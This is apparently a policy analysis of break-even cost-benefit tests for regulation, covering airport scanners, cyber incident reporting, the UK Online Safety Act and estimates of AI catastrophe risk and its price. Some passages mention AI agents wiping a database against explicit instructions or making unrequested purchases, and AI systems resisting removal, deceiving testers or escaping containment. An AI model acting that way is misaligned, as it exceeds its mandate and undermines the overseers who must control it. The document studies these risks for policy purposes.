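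The TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) puts the cost of the scanners at $204.57 million a year. Agency economists estimated the loss if a passenger set off a bomb hidden on the body, for each of five types of aircraft. They assumed that everyone on board would die, valued each life at $9.1 million, and added the cost of a replacement plane and the emergency response. They then divided each total by the scanners' yearly cost.

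| Aircraft | Loss, $ million | Attacks the scanners must avert |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380 | 4,811 | One every 23.5 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | 2,791 | One every 13.6 years |
| Boeing 737-800 | 1,434 | One every 7.0 years |
| Airbus A320 | 1,305 | One every 6.4 years |
| Boeing 737-700 | 1,075 | One every 5.3 years |

The least demanding break-even rate in the range is for the A380, which no US airline flies. For the planes that carry most domestic passengers, the scanners have to avert an attack every five to seven years to break even.

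The $204.57 million also covers 2008 to 2017, and the TSA had spent about two-thirds of it before publishing the rule. The TSA could not recover that money in 2016, so the relevant cost was the expected spending for 2015 to 2017, about $235.6 million a year. With that figure, the break-even range becomes one attack every 4.6 to 20.4 years. The change is small here, but it would be large for a programme with expensive equipment and low running costs.

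The TSA listed four plots as evidence that the threat was real: Richard Reid's shoe bomb in 2001, the underwear bomb of Christmas Day 2009, bombs in printer cartridges in 2010 and another underwear bomb in 2012. No scanner at a US airport would have stopped any of them. Reid boarded in Paris and the 2009 bomber in Amsterdam, the cartridges travelled as cargo from Yemen, and intelligence agencies obtained the 2012 device before anyone could use it. But the plots show that terrorists had non-metallic bombs, which metal detectors can't find, and were willing to use them on planes.

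### Mueller and Stewart's criticism and the TSA's reply

The political scientist John Mueller and the civil engineer Mark Stewart have long argued that American officials spend heavily on homeland security without asking how much risk each measure removes. In 2011 they published their own break-even calculation for airport body scanners. They assumed that a full set of scanners would cost $1.2 billion a year, that a successful attack would cost $2 billion to $50 billion, and that scanners would reduce the risk by 5 to 10 percent. On average, more than one attack every two years would have to originate from US airports for the scanners to be worth their cost.

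The TSA's threshold is far easier to meet, partly because its cost estimate is much lower and partly because the agency never estimated how much scanners reduce the risk. Its table counts only the attacks that scanners avert and that would otherwise have succeeded. If scanners stop only one in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, there would have to be ten times as many such attacks for the scanners to break even. On the TSA's figures, that means one every 2.4 years for the A380 and one every six months for the smallest Boeing. Stewart and Mueller's percentage is low because other things also defeat bombers, including police work, alert passengers and the difficulty of making such a bomb go off. Reid and the 2009 bomber both got on board, but their bombs failed.

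When the TSA asked for comments on its proposal, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) argued in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* that the agency had no good reason to classify its analysis of risk reduction, because officials can publish a cost-benefit analysis without revealing technical details. They also warned that some travellers would avoid the scanners by driving, which is more dangerous than flying. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued in a comment with the same title that the agency wrote its analysis to justify scanners it had already adopted.

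The TSA replied that its figures understate the benefit because they leave out public fear and the damage a successful attack would do to the wider economy. That is true of the TSA's own table, but it doesn't rebut Stewart and Mueller's analysis, whose upper figure of $50 billion is about ten times the agency's highest.

The agency's second argument was that the lack of successful attacks supported the case for scanners, because terrorists may have given up when they saw them. Deterring an attack is a real benefit that a log of confiscated items would not record. But critics pointed out that no attack from a US airport had succeeded between September 2001 and the first scanners either, so the lack of attacks after 2008 is weak evidence of what the scanners added.

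The TSA had the stronger argument about whether the scanners would lead people to drive instead of fly. Some commenters estimated up to 500 extra road deaths a year, and others cited a 2007 study of lost demand for air travel. The agency answered that the study predated the scanners and seemed to measure much larger changes, such as the federal takeover of passenger screening. Still, 22 extra road deaths a year would cost about as much as the scanners, so the agency needed to show that the effect was very small. The comparable risk for an AI rule is that people move from tested models to untested ones.

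Opponents then challenged the rule in court, but the D.C. Circuit denied their petitions in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. United States Department of Homeland Security* and thought none of their arguments strong enough to need a published opinion.

### Cyber incident reports

After ransomware shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier, in 2021, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires operators of essential services to report serious attacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, proposed the detailed rule in 2024. Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity* gives the cost as $2.6 billion before discounting, or $244.6 million a year at a 2 percent discount rate. The rule could cover about 316,000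 organisations, and CISA expected them to submit 210,525 reports.

At that yearly cost, the rule would break even if it prevented one attack as costly as NotPetya every 41 years, or 245 attacks costing $1 million each every year. The second threshold is easier to judge, because attacks of that size are common enough to count.

A report rarely stops the attack it describes. Its value comes from warning others, so the rule can also be tested by calculating what each report must be worth for the rule to break even. Dividing the $2.6 billion cost by the expected number of reports gives about $12,350 per report. If a successful warning saves another firm $1 million, one report in 81 must lead to a successful warning. CISA could check whether reports meet that rate after a few years by following up on a sample of them. The same test would suit the incident-reporting part of the example rule.

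JD Supra's *Navigating Profound Change* gives October 2025 as the deadline for the final rule. CISA missed that deadline and moved its target to May 2026.

### The UK Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires social media and search companies to deal with illegal content and protect children from harmful material. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The Online Safety Act* (2024) adds up the yearly cost of several online harms and calculates that the law would have to reduce the total by 1.3 percent to break even, with a range from 0.9 to 1.7 percent.

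The threshold had been higher while the law was a bill. The UK government's *The Online Safety Bill*, which assessed the 2021 draft, put it at 3.1 percent, and the government's *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024) gives 2.1 percent for the 2022 version. Dividing the annual benefit needed by the threshold gives the annual harm officials counted in each assessment.

| Assessment | Benefit needed per year | Threshold | Harm counted per year |
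|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Bill, 2021 | £201 million | 3.1% | About £6.5 billion |
| Bill, 2022 | £278 million | 2.1% | About £13 billion |
| Act, 2024 | £345 million | 1.3% | About £27 billion |

The law's cost rose by about 70 percent over those three years, but the break-even threshold fell by more than half because officials counted four times as much harm.

Cyberstalking accounts for £218 billion of the £254 billion in harm that officials counted over ten years. If the Act had no effect on cyberstalking, it would have to cut the other six harms by about 9 percent to break even, compared with 1.3 percent across all seven.

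Officials called their approach very conservative because they had left out many harms they couldn't price. But the total also includes harm the Act can't reach. For child sexual abuse involving physical contact, they counted 19 percent of the total cost, the share of offences that police had flagged as having some online element. The flag does not record whether the abuse would have happened anyway.

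The department said it couldn't estimate how much harm the Act would prevent. Instead, it offered scenarios in which a 3 percent reduction in harm would return £2.30 for each pound spent and a 5 percent reduction would return £3.80. These scenarios restate the break-even threshold and aren't evidence that the Act would achieve either reduction.

### Why almost any rule passes when the loss is large enough

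A rule's break-even threshold falls as the assumed loss rises, and nothing limits how large a loss an analyst may assume. If the example rule might prevent a loss of control that killed everyone in the United States, it would break even by preventing one such event every 11 million years, which few people would feel able to rule out.

The test then passes rules that do nothing. Suppose a rule made developers post a warning on their websites, at a cost of $1 million a year. To break even against a $10 trillion loss, it would have to cut the yearly probability of catastrophe by only 1 in 10 million. If we ranked rules by how easily they met their thresholds, this one would be far ahead of the example rule.

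Two rules that contradict each other can also both pass a break-even test. One might require developers to publish their models so that outside researchers can find flaws, and another might forbid publication so that attackers can't remove the safeguards. If each costs $300 million a year, each needs to cut the probability by 3 in 100,000, and someone could plausibly argue that either one would. They can't both reduce the risk, and the one that is wrong increases it. The test misses this because it assumes that a rule reduces the risk and calculates only how large the reduction must be.

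The arithmetic is right. If a rule cuts the yearly chance of a million deaths by 3 in 100,000, then $300 million is a reasonable price for it, and the size of the disaster is no reason to reject the rule. But nobody could ever find out whether the rule had achieved such a cut. A regulator who promises to prevent 245 cyber-attacks a year can be proved wrong within a few years, while one who promises to prevent a single event every 33,000 years can't be, and so has little reason to be careful with the claim.

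Break-even analysis is more useful for misuse than for loss of control. Analysts can compare the break-even threshold for misuse with past attacks, but for loss of control they can compare it only with someone's estimate of the probability.

### What a reviewer should check

The choice of event affects the threshold more than anything else. For the example rule, the threshold ranges from 22 months to 33,000 years across the rows of the table. An agency should therefore show several events, including an ordinary one that the rule is well suited to stop. If it uses a total, as the British officials did, it should also show the result without the largest item.

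The reviewer should then ask what reduction in risk the agency assumes. For the example rule, the earlier guesses about testers, developers and rival models gave a reduction of 20 percent. At that rate, preventing NotPetya-sized attacks would cover the rule's cost only if AI adds at least one every six or seven years. Reducing the risk of loss of control would cover it only if the yearly probability of a million deaths from that cause is at least 15 in 100,000. A reviewer can dispute both of these conditions, but can't do the same with a threshold of "one attack in 33 years" because it leaves out the assumed reduction.

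The basic calculation assumes that the rule reduces the risk in the same year that it costs money. If a year's spending instead reduced the chance of a disaster thirty years later, the threshold would rise from 3 in 100,000 to 5.4 in 100,000 at a discount rate of 2 percent, and to 23 in 100,000 at 7 percent.

Analysts may also credit several rules with preventing the same disaster. The TSA lists air marshals, dog teams and intelligence work alongside scanners, and a bombing prevented by one of these measures can't also be credited to the others. To justify its whole budget of more than $7 billion a year by the A380 scenario, the agency would have to prevent about three such bombings every two years. The same limit applies to AI rules. If the yearly probability of the million-death event is 10 in 100,000, at most three rules costing $300 million each can cover their costs by reducing it. A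 fourth would fail, even though it would pass if analyzed alone. The reviewer should check which existing rules have already been credited with the benefit and credit the new one only with what remains.

A cheaper rule might achieve most of the same result. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) wanted the online safety officials to explain more fully why other approaches, regulatory or not, were unsuitable. The TSA compared scanners with more pat-downs, swabs for traces of explosive, and scanning only some passengers, but it described the advantages and disadvantages in words and gave a break-even threshold only for scanners.

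The break-even calculation is useful when applied to the difference between two options. Suppose incident reporting alone would cost $30 million a year. To break even, it would have to cut the probability of the million-death event by 3 in a million. Adding outside testing and security requirements would cost another $270 million a year, and these would have to cut the probability by a further 27 in a million. If an agency can explain how reporting would help but not how the added requirements would, it has a case for the $30 million rule but not yet for the $300 million one.

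## Putting a price on loss of control from lives and probabilities

A break-even threshold shows how far a rule must reduce the risk, but not how large the risk is. To fill this gap, some economists and philosophers multiply published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by the value of the lives at stake, and work out how much a government should spend to avoid it. The analyst first has to decide which kind of loss of control to price, because the term covers everything from a deleted database to human extinction.

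### Which kinds of loss of control have a price

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sort events into three grades by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A deviation does some harm but is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The team set the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, which is the $1 billion threshold the Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to count a cyber-attack on data as a national event, adjusted for inflation.

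Ordinary accounting works for deviations. In one of the team's examples, a coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. An analyst can add up the repair bills and lost sales from such incidents and count how often they happen, as for any faulty product.

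Bounded loss of control has no historical record, so analysts estimate its losses from other disasters. Stix and colleagues found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, but only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the loss. Eight of the 12 were bounded and four ended in extinction. For half of the 12, the team used existing estimates for the same or a very similar disaster, and for the rest it made its own rough calculations.

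As with misuse, borrowing is reasonable for the loss itself but less so for its duration. An AI system that resists removal could keep the power off longer than a storm would, and the team's graph can't show this because it uses one dollar figure for both severity and persistence.

For strict loss of control, their scale stops at $550 trillion, or about $67,000 for each person alive. Valuing each life at $10 million would give about $82 quadrillion, roughly 150 times as much and 800 times the world's yearly output. No one could pay either sum. The value of a statistical life is based on what people pay to avoid small risks, so an analyst can use it to value a small cut in the chance of extinction, but not extinction itself.

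Neither approach covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose power over their own affairs. Stix and colleagues left out this kind of disempowerment because it is too uncertain. No agency has a money value for it, so an impact assessment could only describe it in words.

### Jones's calculation

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used the value of a statistical life to estimate how much a country should spend to reduce the risk of extinction by AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from a 1 percent risk. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Because the spending would protect the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years, Jones spreads it out. If the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, he suggests that spending 5 to 10 percent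 of income a year could be appropriate. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

The $100,000 would buy complete safety, which is not on sale. Jones therefore built a model in which people divide their income between consumption and measures that lower a single risk of extinction some years ahead. They should keep spending until the last dollar of consumption they give up is worth as much as the extra chance of survival it buys. That gives the condition

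s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is a person's remaining life as a multiple of one year's consumption, and $10 million divided by $56,000 is about 180. Jones thinks effectiveness is plausibly at least 0.01. With a 1 percent risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. On this lower bound the United States should spend about $520 billion a year, some 1,700 times the cost of the example rule.

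Jones's fuller estimate depends on how spending reduces risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent. He also recalculated the result, changing one assumption at a time.

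| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people, as many as now alive, also count | 29.5% |

In the model, it is best to spend nothing if the risk is 0.1 percent, or if spending is a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs.

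These shares look much too high, even using Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 for ten years costs each person about $134,000. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000, and removing the whole risk would be worth only $100,000. The cause seems to be that the model compares ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. Measuring both over ten years divides the lower bound by ten, to 0.18 percent of GDP, or about $52 billion a year.

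The correction changes the baseline more. Spending a year's GDP, $85,000 a person, reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000, so the best policy is to spend nothing. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the best share is about 8 percent of GDP. His conclusion that a country should spend heavily can therefore still hold, but only if the risk is much larger than the 1 percent he started from. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), still says that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

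The model is also unreliable for small programmes. On the baseline assumptions, spending the example rule's $300 million would prevent about 12 expected American deaths, worth $120 million. But Jones chose a smooth curve to describe spending in the trillions, and the cheapest and most effective precautions probably come first, so the model may understate the benefit of a small programme.

Jones has since gone on leave to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI developer Anthropic, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, an announcement from SIEPR, his Stanford research institute. A friend of his who writes the newsletter Platypus Economics notes that Jones wrote his papers on AI risk before the move.

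### Particle colliders and a $400 billion package

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, had made a similar calculation in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). Some people feared that a new particle collider on Long Island might create a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and the chance of the collider causing it at one in 10 million a year, for an expected loss of $60 million a year. Given his rough guess at the value of the research, that loss was enough to push the project's costs above its benefits.

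Posner's $600 trillion is less than $100,000 for each person then alive. At $10 million per person, the expected loss would have been about $6.4 billion a year, more than any plausible value of the physics research. His problem was easier than Jones's in one respect. Physicists had evidence that the probability was tiny, because cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, but no comparable evidence limits the probability for AI.

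In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask how much spending the interests of people now alive can justify. They count only deaths that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would count. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often argue that extinction would also prevent trillions of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think that governments can't use this argument, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices today for minuscule cuts in risk, and voters would reject those sacrifices.

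Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it cuts the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation, out of a population of 330 million. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this over ten years at 7 percent gives $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive.

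Their choices of value and discount rate are cautious, so the result depends mostly on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. To support it, they ask readers to imagine many possible worlds that fit the evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the assumption in a form that is easier to picture. They have better support for the pandemic measures, which they can check against past losses, but they offer no such check for AI. An event like Covid-19 happens about once a century and cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

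AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package's roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. On the same assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI alone would be justified if it cut the decade's risk by about 1.5 in 100,000. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent risk over a century, or about 1 percent a decade. The $10 billion would therefore have to remove about 1/700 of the decade's risk.

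### Where the probabilities come from

All these calculations take their probability of an AI catastrophe from people's opinions. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to the survey's main question about extinction and compares them with those of an audience at a Harvard event. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) debated long-term risks for months.

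*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert Delphi study run over three rounds in late 2025. Its 272 participants answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. They came from 37 countries, according to TechTarget. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question.

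| Who answered | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Tournament, AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| AI Impacts, 1,321 researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, another group | The same, through failure to control AI | No date | Median 10% |
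| 241 language models | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | No date | About 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues, expert panel | Catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI advances unimpeded | No date | Median between 40% and 60% |

The AI Impacts question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An analyst who multiplies the 5 percent by $10 million a life counts disempowerment as death, although the respondents may have meant mostly disempowerment. They also gave no date. If the 5 percent applies to the next ten years, the yearly risk is ten times as high as if it applies to a century.

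The wording of a survey question can double the answer. Researchers gave a median of 5 percent when asked how likely AI is to cause extinction, but a group asked only about extinction from failure to control AI gave 10 percent. The second can't be more likely than the first, because failure to control AI is only one way in which AI might cause extinction. The same survey produced an even larger gap on timing. Researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. Shulman and Thornley, who cite an earlier survey in the series, concede that this sensitivity to wording is a reason to distrust the estimates.

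Survey estimates also depend on who answers. Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited did not reply, and the Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists much higher personal estimates, including about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Language models add little independent evidence, since the researchers who questioned them think their answers probably reflect published polls.

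The superforecasters' good records don't settle the matter in favour of their low figure, because those records come from questions that resolve within months or a few years. Both groups in the tournament also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025. These misses are a reason to expect capable AI sooner, but weaker evidence that such AI will kill everyone.

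The Delphi study has the shortest horizon, which makes it look the most useful for an impact assessment, but its panel counted as catastrophic any outcome with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A million deaths, valued at $10 trillion, are a hundred times the financial threshold. Spread over five years, the 21.5 percent probability implies an expected loss of $4.3 billion a year at the financial threshold and $430 billion a year at the deaths threshold. To cover its cost, the example rule would have to prevent 7 percent of the smaller loss or 0.07 percent of the larger.

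The dangerous capabilities category covers harm from misuse and accidents as well as from AI systems that pursue their own goals, so the 21.5 percent is not a probability of loss of control. The panel's answers also seem high when taken together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. If the other six had a 5 percent chance each and all 24 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 89 percent. The categories overlap, so the implied figure is lower. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

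An assessment needs two probabilities, one without the rule and one with it. The AI Impacts question doesn't mention regulation, so a researcher who expects strict laws may answer 2 percent and one who expects none may answer 20 percent, even if they agree about the technology. Klainerman reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI did state a baseline, putting the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel for estimates with and without "pragmatic mitigations". The experts expected these measures to remove at most about half the risk of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, leaving it above 10 percent. This is the closest these surveys come to estimating what policy could achieve, but it covers a set of measures by governments and companies rather than a single rule.

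For a rule as cheap as the example, the spread in these probabilities matters less than it seems. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent means a yearly risk of about 5 in 100,000, or an expected loss of about $165 billion a year if every American would die. The example rule would cover its cost by removing one part in 550 of that risk, or one part in 5,800 if the risk is 5 percent over a century.

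### Pascal's mugging

A critic can reply that calculations like these would justify anything. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for a man's wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. The man thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a tiny chance of receiving it is worth more than the wallet. If the man goes strictly by expected value, he hands over the wallet.

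In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks arguments for AI regulation have the same structure. He warns that a government could bankrupt itself "chasing phantom risks" if it paid for every remote chance of saving humanity. In such cases, he would have regulators set aside the cost-benefit calculation and require evidence that the problem exists and proof that the proposed solution works. He accepts strict controls when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible.

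One answer to the Pascal's mugging objection is that the risk isn't remote. Shulman and Thornley estimate that an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash. Governments regulate car safety without facing that objection. Platypus Economics estimates that compulsory airbags cost $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life saved.

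But the AI part of the 1 percent is based only on opinions, whereas the airbag figure is based on a count of road deaths. Someone who is 90 percent sure the risk is zero and sees a 10 percent chance that it is 10 percent will also report an average of 1 percent. The mugging objection has force here, because the whole average comes from the one scenario that nobody can check.

A better defence is to cap the loss. If an agency counts only Americans now alive, at $10 million each, the loss can't exceed about $3.4 quadrillion. A measure that cuts the risk by one in a billion is then worth at most $3.4 million, so a very small probability can't justify a very large cost. The mugger's trick works only if the reward can be raised without limit, which an analyst can do only by adding future generations. The agency can describe the loss to future generations in words or show it on a separate line.

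Nobody can demonstrate extinction by AI before it happens, so a regulator who took the first requirement of Broughel's alternative literally would never act in time. A regulator could instead ask for evidence of the steps that lead there, such as AI systems deceiving their testers or leaving the environments meant to contain them, and the incidents of 2026 supply some. His second requirement, evidence that the solution works, is fair for any rule, though agencies can't offer "proof" for most of their existing rules.

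### The cost of delay in lives

The possible benefits of AI are as speculative as the dangers and may be just as large. It is inconsistent to price a disaster that only very powerful AI could cause while pricing only the lost benefits of today's chatbots.

Jones's 2024 paper *The AI Dilemma* examines this trade-off. Platypus Economics illustrates it with a hypothetical AI that raises incomes by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of killing everyone. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer if they survived, but there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone had died. The gamble is worth taking under log utility, which assumes that every 10 percent rise in income adds the same amount to wellbeing.

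The answer changes if wellbeing approaches a ceiling as income grows, as Jones assumed in his 2025 paper on spending. With the value of life in that paper, becoming 45 times richer raises yearly wellbeing by about 85 percent under log utility but only about 22 percent with the ceiling. We can't test which curve is right for incomes that nobody has ever had, so the choice between them is as hard to defend as any probability of extinction.

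Longer lives are a stronger reason to develop AI quickly than higher incomes are. Jones found that people should accept quite large risks if AI also reduces mortality. If AI would double a person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, they could face a 50 percent chance of immediate death and still expect to live 40 more years on average. This calculation counts only people now alive and values each year equally, but most cost-benefit analysis starts from similar assumptions.

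The same method gives a price for delay. About 3 million Americans die each year. If powerful AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 300,000 more deaths, a loss of $3 trillion at $10 million per life. A one-year pause would then be worth its cost only if it cut the risk of extinction by at least about 0.09 percentage points. That is about a fiftieth of the risk if the risk is 5 percent, and nearly a quarter if it is 0.38 percent. For a one-week delay, the threshold is about 0.0017 percentage points.

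These thresholds are probably somewhat high. Most people who die of disease are old and would gain fewer years from a cure than the average person would lose in an extinction. But a delay doesn't always lower the risk. The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that the world may be in a dangerous period that ends when people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety. If so, faster growth could reduce the total risk by shortening that period.

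The objection is therefore strong against a long pause but weaker against testing, since the example rule delays each model by a week. Government funding for safety research need not delay anything. In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes AI will arrive and asks only how much to spend on making it safer, so his conclusions there don't contradict the 2024 paper.

### Whether a given rule lowers the risk

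Shulman and Thornley estimate the benefits of a whole package of measures, and Jones estimates the benefits of spending in general. Neither estimate applies to a particular rule without evidence that the rule reduces the risk at the rate assumed. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research, which is a very different policy from compulsory testing.

Testing may be of limited help because outside testers would have no agreed threshold at which to stop a model. Stix and colleagues report no consensus on which capabilities an AI system needs to cause a loss of control, or on how capable it must be. They therefore recommend restricting what AI systems may do and what they can access, especially in settings such as the military and critical infrastructure. The example rule requires no such restrictions, although its security and reporting duties might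 help in other ways.

A rule could also make things worse. Broughel argues that a pause or ban on well-intentioned developers could let rogue states or criminals take the lead. Testing could backfire if companies became careless about supervising a system after it passed.

Uncertainty about whether the example rule raises or lowers the risk matters more than the choice between 0.38 and 5 percent. Suppose an analyst accepts the superforecasters' figure, which implies an expected loss of $165 billion a year, and thinks the rule has a 60 percent chance of cutting the risk by 1 percent of its current level and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. On average the rule removes 0.2 percent of the risk, worth $330 million a year, which just covers its cost. If she lowers the 60 percent to 55, the benefit halves to $165 million and the rule no longer covers its cost. Below 50 percent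 the rule does harm on average, and a higher estimate of the risk makes that harm larger.

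## Building loss estimates from imagined scenarios and near misses

A survey can give an analyst a probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't explain how the catastrophe would happen, so nobody can check the steps leading to it. Two older methods start from particular events. Insurers estimate the cost of a detailed hypothetical disaster. Nuclear engineers take a near miss, an event that could have led to serious harm but did not, and calculate how close it came to causing that harm.

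### The terrorism data call

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers lacked the data to price terrorism, and many raised their premiums sharply or stopped covering it, according to a committee report from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government shares the losses from a large attack. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the terms for 2025. An insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business the programme covers. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest if the industry's losses exceed $200 million. The programme does not cover losses above $100 billion in a year.

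The Treasury sends insurers a "data call" every year to estimate what it might owe. Since 2017, each one has included a hypothetical attack. The scenario is new each time (Federal Register, 2026).

In its 2024 data call, the U.S. Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium-137 in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The Treasury specified the street corner, the size of the bomb and the wind, which would carry the contamination about 10 kilometres to the north-east over some 79 square kilometres. An insurer knows which buildings and employers it covers in that area and what each policy would pay, so it can estimate its losses without any record of similar attacks. The Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) gives the estimates by type of insurer.

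| Type of insurer | Insured loss, $ million | Federal payment, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Captives, which companies own to insure themselves | 5,766 | 4,361 |
| Larger US insurers | 3,648 | 0 |
| Foreign insurers selling specialised cover | 730 | 165 |
| Total | 10,144 | 4,526 |

The larger US insurers would get nothing from the government because their losses would stay within their deductibles. The Treasury would recover 140 percent of what it paid, about $6.3 billion, through surcharges on commercial policyholders.

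The $10.1 billion understates the harm to society. It leaves out small insurers, uninsured property, and liability claims, the last of which made up 12 percent of insured losses after September 2001. For employees in the contaminated area, insurers counted only medical expenses, while an impact assessment would also value the expected deaths. The figure can still be used in a break-even analysis. If each attack cost this much, the example rule would have to prevent one every 34 years to break even.

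In the exercise, insurers estimate what the attack would cost if it happened but not how likely it is, so an analyst still can't work out an expected loss.

### Dark Speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the probability as well and applying the exercise to frontier AI. The paper starts by comparing frontier AI with new drugs. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like. With frontier AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Analysts who rely on past events then assume that the worst event so far is about the worst possible, which Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

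In each round of dark speculation, an agency, which could be a government office, a non-profit organisation or an insurer, writes a detailed story of one disaster. It sends the story to a separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers. They estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost, and also keep updating their figures for disasters that have occurred. The agency combines both sets of figures into one estimate for the decision-maker, publishes it with the story, and starts the next round.

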